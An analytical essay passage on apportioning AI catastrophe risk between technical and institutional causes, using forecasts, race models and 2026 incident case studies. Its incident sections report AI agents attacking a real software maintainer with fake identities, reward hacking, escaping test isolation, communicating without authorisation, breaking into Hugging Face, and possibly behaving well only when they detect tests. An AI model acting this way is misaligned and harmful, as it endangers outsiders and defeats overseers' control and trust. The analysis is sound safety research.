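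The table groups these estimates by the level of effort they assume. It also includes the median answers from Clarke's survey, where respondents estimated the risk with and without the work of longtermists and their allies.

| Forecaster | Outcome | Little or no special effort (L) | Expected effort (P) | Careful effort (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Takeover by systems humans build | 50% | 15% | – |
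| Christiano, 2023 | Any AI takeover | perhaps 80–90%, if there is never any effort | 22% | – |
| Clarke's respondents, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 25% | 10% | – |
| Forum commenter | AI takeover | 50%, or possibly P | – | 5% |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | AI systems turn on humanity | over 50% | – | – |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Total catastrophe | – | – | about 15% |

(Kokotajlo's first figure assumes that current conditions continue, which includes whatever safety work companies do while racing.)

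No row in the table is complete. Christiano and Clarke's respondents compared the effort they expected with less effort, while Kokotajlo and the commenter considered what much more effort would do. Calling all of these differences "the effect of care" combines risk that people are already likely to remove with risk that they are likely to leave in place.

Christiano, Kokotajlo and the commenter all give estimates of about 50% or more if little effort is made. Christiano chose 50% partly because he had very little idea how real a problem takeover would be, so they agree less than the figures suggest. The estimates for careful effort, 5% and 15%, are also fairly close, though they concern different outcomes and different kinds of care. If these were the only estimates, there would be little disagreement to explain about the risk that remains with careful effort.

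But people who publish two numbers are an unusual group, because anyone who thinks careful effort would make hardly any difference has little reason to work out a second estimate. Some people who responded to Plan A seem to hold that view. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement gave a 98% chance of extinction, or at least the loss of any real human control over the future, if the major labs carry on in anything like their present way. The commenter thought that regulating the research without stopping it would not lower the risk of extinction much. That implies a residual risk of perhaps 90% or more under a plan like Plan A, although the commenter admitted to only skimming it.

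Soares gives no number, but thezvi reports that he also doubted Plan A would work as written, though he called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. He hoped that trying it might produce evidence alarming enough to persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he thought "has a shot". Kokotajlo and Soares both expect disaster if the race continues, so they differ mainly on R, here the risk that would remain after a decade of careful, supervised development. Including the 98% commenter, estimates of R under this kind of plan run from about 15% to over 90%.

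Bensinger's survey gives almost the opposite result. Subtracting its two means leaves a residual of about ten points both for MIRI respondents and for people at other named organisations. The groups differed far more on the risk that a giant research effort would remove, which was 70% for MIRI respondents and 19% for the others. Respondents' comments showed that the subtraction is unreliable, but the wording of the questions alone can't easily explain a 51-point difference in one part and almost none in the other.

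The level of effort assumed probably explains the reversal. Suppose a forecaster thinks alignment would take careful people 50 years. If careful effort means ten years of work, a catastrophe that follows it counts toward the residual risk, because that effort was not enough. If careful effort means two centuries of research, the same catastrophe counts toward the excess. The same views may therefore give a very pessimistic forecaster a high R under Plan A and a low R by Bensinger's standard. The estimates are few, but they suggest that forecasters differ mostly in the residual when careful effort means a managed slowdown of about a decade, and mostly in the excess when it means as much time as the problem needs.

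How long people can hold back therefore matters more than whether each part of the risk is labelled technical or institutional. Kokotajlo prefers Plan A to Plan S mainly because he expects a complete shutdown to collapse eventually and development to then go ahead at full speed. He said that becoming convinced that governments could keep such agreements stable for decades would be a strong argument for something much more like Plan S.

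## Why do the technical and institutional shares not add up to the whole?

Residual risk and excess risk add up to the overall probability by definition, but that calculation varies only the developers' conduct. A forecaster can also estimate how much the risk would fall if alignment turned out to be easy. That reduction and the reduction from better conduct often add up to more than the whole risk.

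The company that rushed out a model, even though the model kept disabling its monitoring software, could have prevented the disaster with four more months of retraining. A training method that never produced such a model would also have prevented it. When a catastrophe requires both a hard technical problem and careless developers, removing either one prevents it, so it counts towards the reduction in risk from each.

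### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers. Alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and developers have a 60% chance of being careless in either case.

| | Chance of this combination | Chance of catastrophe if it occurs | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, careless developers | 30% | 80% | 24.0 points |
| Hard problem, careful developers | 20% | 30% | 6.0 points |
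| Easy problem, careless developers | 30% | 10% | 3.0 points |
| Easy problem, careful developers | 20% | 1% | 0.2 points |
| Total | 100% | | 33.2 points |

If every developer were careful, the risk would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 1% = 15.5%, a reduction of 17.7 points, or 53%. If instead the problem were certain to be easy and developers stayed as careless as before, the risk would be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1% = 6.4%, a reduction of 26.8 points, or 81%. The two reductions add up to 134% of the original risk.

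Making both changes would still leave a risk of 1%, so together they would remove only 32.2 percentage points. The reductions from making each change separately add up to 44.5 points. That sum is 12.3 points too high because it double-counts catastrophes that either change alone would prevent.

| What would prevent the catastrophe | Points |
|---|---|
| Careful developers, but not an easy problem | 5.4 |
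| An easy problem, but not careful developers | 14.5 |
| Either one | 12.3 |
| Neither | 1.0 |

(The table assumes that no catastrophe would need both changes to prevent it.)

The definitions of technical and institutional failure assign the whole overlap to institutions, because the only test is whether care would have helped. A forecaster who instead tested whether an easier problem would have helped would attribute 26.8 points to difficulty, leaving only 5.4 points, or 16% of the risk, to institutions. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the example, yet one could report that institutions account for 53% of the risk and the other 16%.

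### The same problem in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have long had to deal with overlapping shares. Their "attributable fraction" is the proportion of disease that would disappear if a risk factor's effect did. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, defines it as

(P(D) − P(D | Ē)) / P(D),

where P(D) is the overall probability of disease and P(D | Ē) is the probability among people without the exposure. If catastrophe is the disease and carelessness the exposure, this is excess risk divided by overall risk, which gives the 53% in the example.

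Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, imagine 1,000 people, some of whom smoke, work with asbestos or do both. Of the 35 who fall ill, 21 would have stayed healthy without either one of the two exposures. Another nine cases are due to smoking alone. Removing smoking would therefore prevent 30 of the 35 cases, or 86%. Removing asbestos would prevent 25, or 71%, and the total is 157%. (The paper prints 61% for asbestos, evidently a slip.)

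Sums above 100% are common with real data. According to *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* (2022), the fractions of heart disease from narrowed arteries attributed to each risk factor add up to almost 270%, and those for lung cancer add up to 133%.

The usual explanation is the sufficient-cause model in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005). A "sufficient cause" is a complete set of conditions, called components, that together produce a disease. If any component is missing, that set doesn't produce the disease. The strength of a component's effect also depends on how common the other components are. In the worked example, universal care removes 30 points of risk if the problem is certain to be hard, but only 5.4 points if it is certain to be easy. Someone with these numbers who came to think the problem was more likely to be hard should therefore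 expect universal care to remove more risk. This would not be true of Ada, who thinks that careful developers would also fail at most hard versions of the problem.

Levine also warns about broad definitions. A researcher could attribute 100% of breast cancer to being over 15 years old and learn nothing about its causes. Similarly, if "careless" means anything short of ten thousand researchers working for two centuries, nearly every possible future is careless, and a forecaster can blame carelessness for most of the risk without knowing much about what would go wrong.

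### Dividing the overlap

A forecaster who wants shares that add up can average each factor's effect over the two possible orders of removal. Care removes 17.7 points if it comes first and 5.4 if the problem has already become easy, for an average of 11.55. An easy problem removes 26.8 points if it comes first and 14.5 if it comes second, for an average of 20.65. The remaining 1 point belongs to neither factor, and the three figures add up to 33.2. With only two factors, this method splits the 12.3-point overlap equally between them.

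The result is known as the Shapley split, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. It is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Members who contribute equally get equal shares.
- A member who contributes nothing gets nothing.
- If two ventures are combined, each member's share is the sum of their shares in the two.

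These conditions are sensible for sharing money, but they don't show how much of a catastrophe carelessness causes. Halving the overlap is a convention, and the result depends on how the factors are listed. Suppose the forecaster decides that a hard problem consists of two separate obstacles, and that removing either one would make it easy. There are now three factors, so carelessness gets a third of the overlap instead of half, and its share drops from 11.55 points to 9.5, even though neither the risk nor the effect of care has changed. Splitting carelessness into hasty companies and weak regulators could shift the shares the other way.

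Another approach puts the overlap in a separate category. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (2023) applies it to five risk factors for cancer of the oesophagus. The factors' separate fractions add up to 115.8%, so the paper attributes 41.9% of the deaths to single factors, about 33% to combinations of factors, and the remaining 25% to other causes. This approach seems more useful for AI risk too, since the 12.3 points are the part of the danger that people can reduce through either research or better conduct.

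The order of removal matters even when both causes are institutional. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that race because each wants the commercial prize for arriving early and because each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The racing companies face a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project as an illustration. A common limit on research would lower it to about 6%.

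Removing the prize first lowers the risk to 12%, which is 91% of the possible reduction. But if the companies already count all the danger they add, removing the prize accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, so the split also depends on how dangerous the technology is.

### How difficulty affects conduct

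Difficulty and conduct are probably not independent, although the worked example treats them as if they were. The alignment tax is one reason. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models the tax as a spending choice. Each developer divides its money between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which helps it compete. The more safety costs, the further a careful developer falls behind its competitors.

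Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use an extreme case to show how this affects behaviour. Nobody could cause a catastrophe with AI systems as weak as those of 2010, so building nothing stronger would be safe. But developers would have to give up so much that many would refuse. Dung and Mai therefore count unwillingness to accept the tax among the ways alignment techniques can fail, along with technical problems such as a sudden jump in capability. Carlsmith's difficulty premise also allows for the tax, since it compares aligned systems with misaligned ones that are still tempting to deploy.

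In the worked example, a high tax might make developers careless 80% of the time if the problem is hard and 40% of the time if it is easy. They are still careless 60% of the time overall, but the risk rises from 33.2% to 37.3% because carelessness now coincides with a hard problem more often. Making the problem easy would remove 32.7 points, or 88% of the risk. However, 1.8 of those points come from developers behaving better when the tax is lower, and it is unclear whether to call them technical or institutional.

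Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats the loss of usefulness from a safety measure as an important predictor of whether the measure is politically feasible, but possibly less than half of the explanation. A precaution that sacrifices little usefulness may still meet resistance, and a government may impose one that sacrifices a lot.

### A race in which safety costs speed

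*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which carelessness comes entirely from the incentives. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

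A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Taking full precautions always lowers a team's score by one point. If µ is 10, differences in skill are usually larger than that, so a strong team can be careful and still win. If µ is 0.5, any team that takes no precautions beats every team that takes full precautions. A low µ therefore works much like a high alignment tax.

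Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same s. Each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected benefit is εse/µ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The teams have no reason to change their safety further once the benefit and cost are equal:

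se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

Dividing that 50% between technology and conduct makes little sense, because each would get a share of 100%. Doubling µ, which Armstrong and colleagues think depends largely on the technology, would remove all of the risk, and so would halving the enmity between the teams.

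The calculation is different if teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take more risk to make up for their lack of skill. If all capabilities are public, what matters is the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) for letting the leader win. It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if its advantage is large enough. A leader far ahead can be careful, but one with a close rival takes almost no precautions.

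With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any capabilities, even its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if all are public. Extra information usually increases the danger in this model, though public capabilities can be safer than private ones if enmity and µ are both low. Adding teams also usually increases the danger, except when capabilities are private and µ is high. In that case, a larger field makes it less likely that a weak, reckless team will win.

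The model assumes that teams can always choose complete safety, and that a team that does so never causes a disaster. This sets residual risk, R, to zero, which limits the model's use for estimating it. Every disaster therefore counts as an institutional failure, even though a fact about the technology helps determine how much risk the teams take.

### When better safety methods encourage risk

Armstrong and colleagues keep the technology fixed. A later model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe (2022) considers what happens when safety methods improve. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model with a curve showing the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A developer on this curve has to accept more risk to gain performance.

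An alignment breakthrough makes a system safer at the same level of performance. Developers get the full safety benefit if they leave performance unchanged, but competition gives them a strong reason to use some of the improvement to build more powerful systems. This is called risk compensation. Drivers may similarly go faster when they wear seatbelts. In most such cases people offset only part of the safety gain, but competition between AI developers could lead them to offset all of it.

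Developers can trade safety for performance only until further performance becomes too expensive, a point Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. Companies that care little about safety may already have reached it, in which case a better safety method would make their systems safer. Moderately careful companies have held back some performance and can offset a small improvement in safety by holding back less, so only a large improvement is sure to help. In the model, total risk can even rise after a breakthrough, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

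In Gan's model, if safety research produced knowledge 25% faster and companies kept to their old plans, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, the companies raise the share of computing power they spend on making systems more capable from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Their response also offsets roughly a quarter to a third of the gain from larger improvements. These figures depend on many assumed inputs, but they show that a breakthrough can be partly offset and still be well worth having.

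Risk compensation can happen without competition. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell studies a single laboratory that wants capable AI and also wants to survive. Safety work lets the laboratory have more capability at the same level of risk, so it may use the whole benefit to gain capability and end up no safer. It may even accept more risk than before if it had previously thought the technology too dangerous to use at all.

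Trammell gives the example of aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was safe enough to be popular, further improvements greatly reduced the risk of each flight, because passengers had very little to gain from more reckless flying. Trammell does not claim to know whether AI will follow the same pattern, which depends partly on how much developers could still gain from taking risks.

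A lower alignment tax makes developers more willing to make their systems safe, but risk compensation works in the opposite direction, because safer systems make it less risky to push for more performance. In the worked example, an easy problem lowered the risk to 6.4% only because developers stayed as careless as before. The risk would be higher if they became more careless and lower if they became more careful.

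### Visible and hidden difficulty

Developers can respond to a danger only if they know about it. If a system behaves well until it has real power, developers who overestimate its safety will take the same risks they would take with a safer system.

Developers who can see that the problem is hard could therefore be more careful just when care matters most. In the worked example, suppose they are careless 40% of the time if the problem is hard and 80% of the time if it is easy. They are again careless 60% of the time overall, but the risk is only 29.1%.

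| | Careless if hard | Careless if easy | Overall risk | Risk if everyone were made careful | Risk in cases where developers happen to be careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 60% | 33.2% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| High alignment tax | 80% | 40% | 37.3% | 15.5% | 8% |
| Visible danger brings caution | 40% | 80% | 29.1% | 15.5% | 23% |

The last two columns correspond to the two readings of a conditional estimate. In the first of them, everyone is made careful, which doesn't change how hard the problem is, so the risk is 15.5% in every row. In the last column, the developers' care is also evidence of how hard the problem is. It mostly suggests an easy problem if a high tax discourages care, but a hard one if visible danger encourages it. Someone with the same beliefs about what care achieves could therefore report a residual risk of 8%, 15.5% or 23%.

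A model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), which Gan summarises, gives some support to the idea that obvious danger slows a race. In the model, two companies can race forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. Pacing is harder to sustain when the companies can hide their capabilities from each other.

Experimental evidence is less encouraging. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them a step and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised that player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

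Players who knew they faced a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those who knew they faced 60%. Their rivals' behaviour mattered more. Players tended to choose unsafe development after their rival did, and falling behind also made unsafe choices more likely. The findings about rivals came from exploratory analysis, and the players risked only their own payoffs rather than a disaster for everyone. Still, knowing the danger may not be enough to restrain developers who think they are losing.

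*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models races between states and suggests that a competitor's position also matters. In the model, a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits to use a risky technology unless it catches up, while a very hostile state that is only slightly behind is willing to cut corners. A forecaster therefore can't estimate how likely a competing state is to be careless without considering who is ahead and how hostile the rivals are to each other.

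### Is "no effort" a coherent assumption?

All these calculations assume that conduct can change while everything else stays the same. Christiano doubted this when he gave his estimates with and without policy effort. He found it hard to say what "no policy effort whatsoever" would mean, or to separate government regulation from companies' voluntary measures. He thought this made his own conditional number seriously ambiguous.

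Levine describes a similar problem with estimates of how many deaths obesity causes. People could lose weight through better diets, liposuction or famine, and mortality would change differently in each case. The number of deaths that "eliminating obesity" would prevent therefore has no clear meaning until someone specifies how to eliminate it. Similarly, developers could become careful because of a liability law, a treaty or a frightening accident. A treaty might slow the whole industry, while a liability law might mainly improve testing, so there is no single figure for the risk that remains once developers are careful.

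Someone replying to Christiano raised the further difficulty that the amount of policy needed depends on the technical problem. If a small team could secretly build a superintelligence in a few months with a few graphics chips, governments would need extremely intrusive controls to prevent a disaster. If the technical problem were different, much milder measures might be enough. The person was fairly confident that such a project would eventually be possible, and expected alignment to be far harder than building the system, in a way that many builders would not notice.

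This makes it risky to define careful effort as "enough" effort. In the worked example, careful developers still face a 30% risk if the problem is hard. If "careful" meant doing whatever was needed to cut that to 1%, the residual risk would drop from 15.5% to 1%, and nearly all the danger would appear to be institutional. A forecaster can avoid this by choosing a fixed level of effort, such as a licensing system for large data centres. That system might be ample if dangerous AI needs a large data centre, but almost useless if a small team can build it without one.

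## Can actual AI incidents be attributed to one kind of failure?

In the summer of 2026, AI systems attacked real people and companies during safety tests, and the organisations running the tests published detailed accounts. The incidents were far from catastrophic, but they can be used to try separating technical from institutional failure. Engineers have had to do something similar with oil platforms and spacecraft.

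### How engineers count organisational causes

Probabilistic risk analysis estimates the chance that a complex system fails from the performance of its parts and operators. Paté-Cornell (1990), in *Organizational Aspects of Engineering System Safety*, argued that this is partly why engineers tend to look for technical remedies, even though organisational errors are often at the root of the failure. Her answer was to put the organisation into the calculation. The analyst estimates how often an organisation makes a given error, such as approving a flawed design, and how likely the system is to fail when it does. In its simplest form,

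P(failure) = Σ P(e) × P(failure | e),

where the sum covers every possible error e, and also the case of no error.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers miss a serious flaw in one platform out of ten, and that a flawed platform has a 1% chance of collapsing in a given year, compared with 0.1% for a sound one. The yearly risk for a new platform is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.19%. Halving the missed flaws through better reviewing would cut the risk by about a quarter, to 0.145%. An engineer can then work out how much extra steel would achieve the same reduction and compare the costs.

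Paté-Cornell made this comparison for a common type of offshore platform that stands on a steel frame. She estimated that better design review could make the platforms substantially more reliable, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of adding enough steel to get the same result. The estimates are coarse, but they avoid the problem of overlapping causes because they depend on what each remedy would prevent, not on how much weak steel or poor review contributed to a collapse.

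The method also works backwards from a disaster. *Learning from the Piper Alpha Accident* (Paté-Cornell, 1993) examines the 1988 fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea. It traces the technical sequence of events back to the human decisions behind it, and then to the structure, procedures and culture behind those decisions.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) reached a similar view of NASA. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003, killing its crew of seven, after a piece of insulating foam had damaged its left wing during launch. The board's summary, which Spaceflight Now reproduced, gives organisational causes as much weight as the physical one. The board criticised managers for relying on past success instead of testing why systems were not performing as required. It also found that organisational barriers had blocked safety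 information and stifled professional disagreement. On the board's account the accident needed both kinds of cause, so equal weight does not mean that each was responsible for half of it.

These investigations suggest testing whether the harm from an AI incident would still have happened if the organisation had followed good practice known at the time. In this section, "careful effort" means only the measures that the organisation or its peers already used. This is a far lower standard than Bensinger's two centuries of research.

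The test's result for Columbia is fairly clear for the years before the flight. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier missions, and proper testing might have led NASA to fix the problem or stop flying. The flight itself is harder to judge. According to Vindy Archives' *NASA culture at fault*, managers missed chances to assess possible damage to the wing, but knowing about the damage would have saved the crew only if someone could then have repaired the shuttle or rescued them.

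Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) observe in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that organisational factors play a role in almost all accidents. An investigator who finds such a factor has therefore learned little until they know whether the accident would have happened without it.

### The AI Security Institute's July test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it gave seven models cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks, in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, across ten of these runs, that went beyond the test and affected the real internet. Anthropic's Claude model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project, then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI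 stopped all the runs within an hour of its first security alert and found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI lists several causes that concern its own conduct. It had deliberately left internet access on and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off, to see the full extent of what the models could do. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not succeed within the rules.

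All this appears to have been normal for such tests, but it fell short of good practice that AISI already followed elsewhere. AISI says that open internet access and disabled safeguards were common in such tests, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access was standard for AISI's cyber testing at the time. But AISI also says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and admits it was too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. Similar controls here would probably have kept the attack away from real people. The case for institutional failure is therefore strong, though AISI was no more careless than its peers.

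The technical evidence comes mostly from replays. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to submit the malicious code, this time in a simulation without internet access. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. But when they interrupted the model to ask about the plan, about four statements were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds.

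Misinformation about the target therefore can't fully explain the attack. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. All the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers' projects have one too.

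In 25 further replays, the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, and the model continued in only three. If careful effort means a clear prohibition, the residual risk in this small simulated world is therefore 12%. Adding a well-guarded network would probably bring it close to zero for this model, since AISI found no sign that any agent had tried to break out of its test environment. These figures apply only to a model already in the middle of an attack, but they show how much the residual risk depends on the level of care.

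Even if the model was misaligned, this was a technical failure only if Anthropic could not have trained a better model with careful effort. The replays can't show whether it could have, and Järviniemi and colleagues had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. But they also compared eight models on 100 other simulated scenarios, where Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, another later Anthropic model, never did.

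If the newer models really are better behaved, Anthropic found a remedy within months, and the fault in Mythos 5 looks much less like a problem people can't solve. But the newer models also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test, which may be why they behaved well. The researchers could not tell whether this suspicion or a real improvement explained the better behaviour.

Anthropic's view of some similar incidents changed over the summer. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests run with an outside partner. Forkast reports that Anthropic described the event as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration made this false. By September Anthropic had identified a cause in the model as well as the misconfiguration.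 *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) found, as Järviniemi and colleagues summarise it, that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards concluding that its targets were simulated.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident went further. In July 2026, agents in its internal cybersecurity tests, most of them running on an unreleased research model, escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

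OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns of misalignment behind this:

- Reward hacking, which means completing a task in an unintended way to earn a higher reward. This kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and the training then reinforced it.
- Persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198.
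- Unauthorised communication between agents that were supposed to work separately.
- Agents adopting goals from other agents.

All four are about the models, but OpenAI's timeline also includes a good deal about what people did. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to the same test. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. An outage in early July led responders to a serious compromise of an internal system. They repaired it and the tests resumed on 7 July, but the leaders of the response did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. The next day agents reached the internet again. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, nearly a week after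 the break-in.

The test of known good practice gives a firmer answer here than in the AISI case, because OpenAI was already using better practice elsewhere. The company concludes in its technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI had switched them off in the tests to measure the model's full abilities. The isolation failed partly because of previously unknown software flaws, which ordinary maintenance would not have fixed, but people had several weeks of warning that it was failing.

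It is less certain what those warnings could have achieved. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, makes a stronger claim. Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI did respond on 5 July, but that wasn't enough. An earlier response would have prevented the breach only if OpenAI had understood the problem well enough to keep the tests closed.

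The institutional lapse may also have made the technical problem worse. OpenAI says it trained the research model during the weeks when agents had their unintended message board and internet access. If staff had recognised the problem in May and shut off both, the model might have learned less about using them. OpenAI thinks the habit of unauthorised communication began with training that taught agents to work in teams, so some of it might have appeared anyway. Measuring the lapse's effect would require training a similar model without it and comparing the two.

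Very little is public about why the staff decided as they did. The on-call responders may have been under pressure to finish the evaluation, or may not have understood what they were seeing. Carlsmith would call the first a failure of restraint and the second a failure of risk evaluation. OpenAI was still reviewing its handling of such incidents when it published the report. METR, an outside evaluator, and Redwood Research investigated independently, but they assessed the models' behaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted earlier as thezvi, complained about this gap in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). He notes that OpenAI's report includes essentially no verbatim reasoning from its models or its employees, and objects that the company treats the problem as mostly prosaic.

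### A model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

OpenAI's tests caught a technical problem and the company gave up a launch, unlike the company in the earlier example, whose directors released a model despite their testers' warnings. There was no harm, so neither kind of failure occurred. The case is useful mainly as evidence that a leading developer can hold back when its own tests find a problem, at least when the result is a delay.

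It is weaker evidence about how hard alignment is. A company that had promised stricter alignment requirements only a month earlier still produced a model that failed its tests, which suggests that paying attention to the problem doesn't immediately solve it. But OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If OpenAI had fixed the fault by then, the fix took only weeks. If the new model was only better at passing the tests, the delay achieved much less.

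It is also hard to tell how strict OpenAI's standard was. AISI had tested the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. In the comparison by Järviniemi and colleagues, it tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. That figure may not reflect its behaviour in real use, because AISI had turned off the filters designed to block such behaviour, and in 89% of the runs the model stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. Still, OpenAI released that model and held back the next one. The next model may have been worse, or OpenAI may have raised its standard after the summer. Deciding between these explanations would require the pass mark and both models' scores on the same tests.

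### From incidents to estimates of catastrophe

These events don't provide a frequency that a forecast could use, and none of them came close to AI takeover. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or 21%. When Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for incidents like the ones it had disclosed in July, it found four, all in tests built by the same partner. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 20 million, mostly because AISI's agents had a hard hacking task and an open internet connection, while most of Anthropic's transcripts did not come from such conditions.

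The incidents are more useful as evidence about how AI companies behave, although a few cases can't move a forecast very far. Suppose a forecaster considers two views equally likely, a hopeful one in which AI companies act on a serious warning four times out of five, and a gloomy one in which they do so once in five. After learning that OpenAI let its tests continue in June, the forecaster should put 80% on the gloomy view. After learning that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, they should return to 50%. This calculation treats the two decisions as independent, but the same company made both within about three months, and the first incident probably influenced the second decision. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In Carlsmith's argument, the disempowerment premise depends in large part on whether people learn from such warnings, so the change in OpenAI's behaviour may matter more than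 either decision alone.

The incidents are much less informative about difficulty, because these models were weak enough for ordinary measures to work. A human maintainer turned down the malicious code, and security alerts exposed both sets of agents. Under the test of known good practice, nearly every incident involving such weak models will count as institutional, since somebody can nearly always point to a precaution that would have stopped it. The same precaution might not stop a more capable system. Ada, who expects most of the danger to come from systems that defeat careful developers, could agree that every incident in 2026 was institutional without lowering her 35%.

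The public record also includes only incidents that somebody noticed. A model that recognised its tests and behaved perfectly until it had real power would not appear in it. The newer Anthropic models' awareness of being tested makes this more than a theoretical worry. A fall in the number of incidents could mean that alignment is improving or that tests are detecting fewer failures, and a forecaster who can't tell which shouldn't revise R much in either direction.

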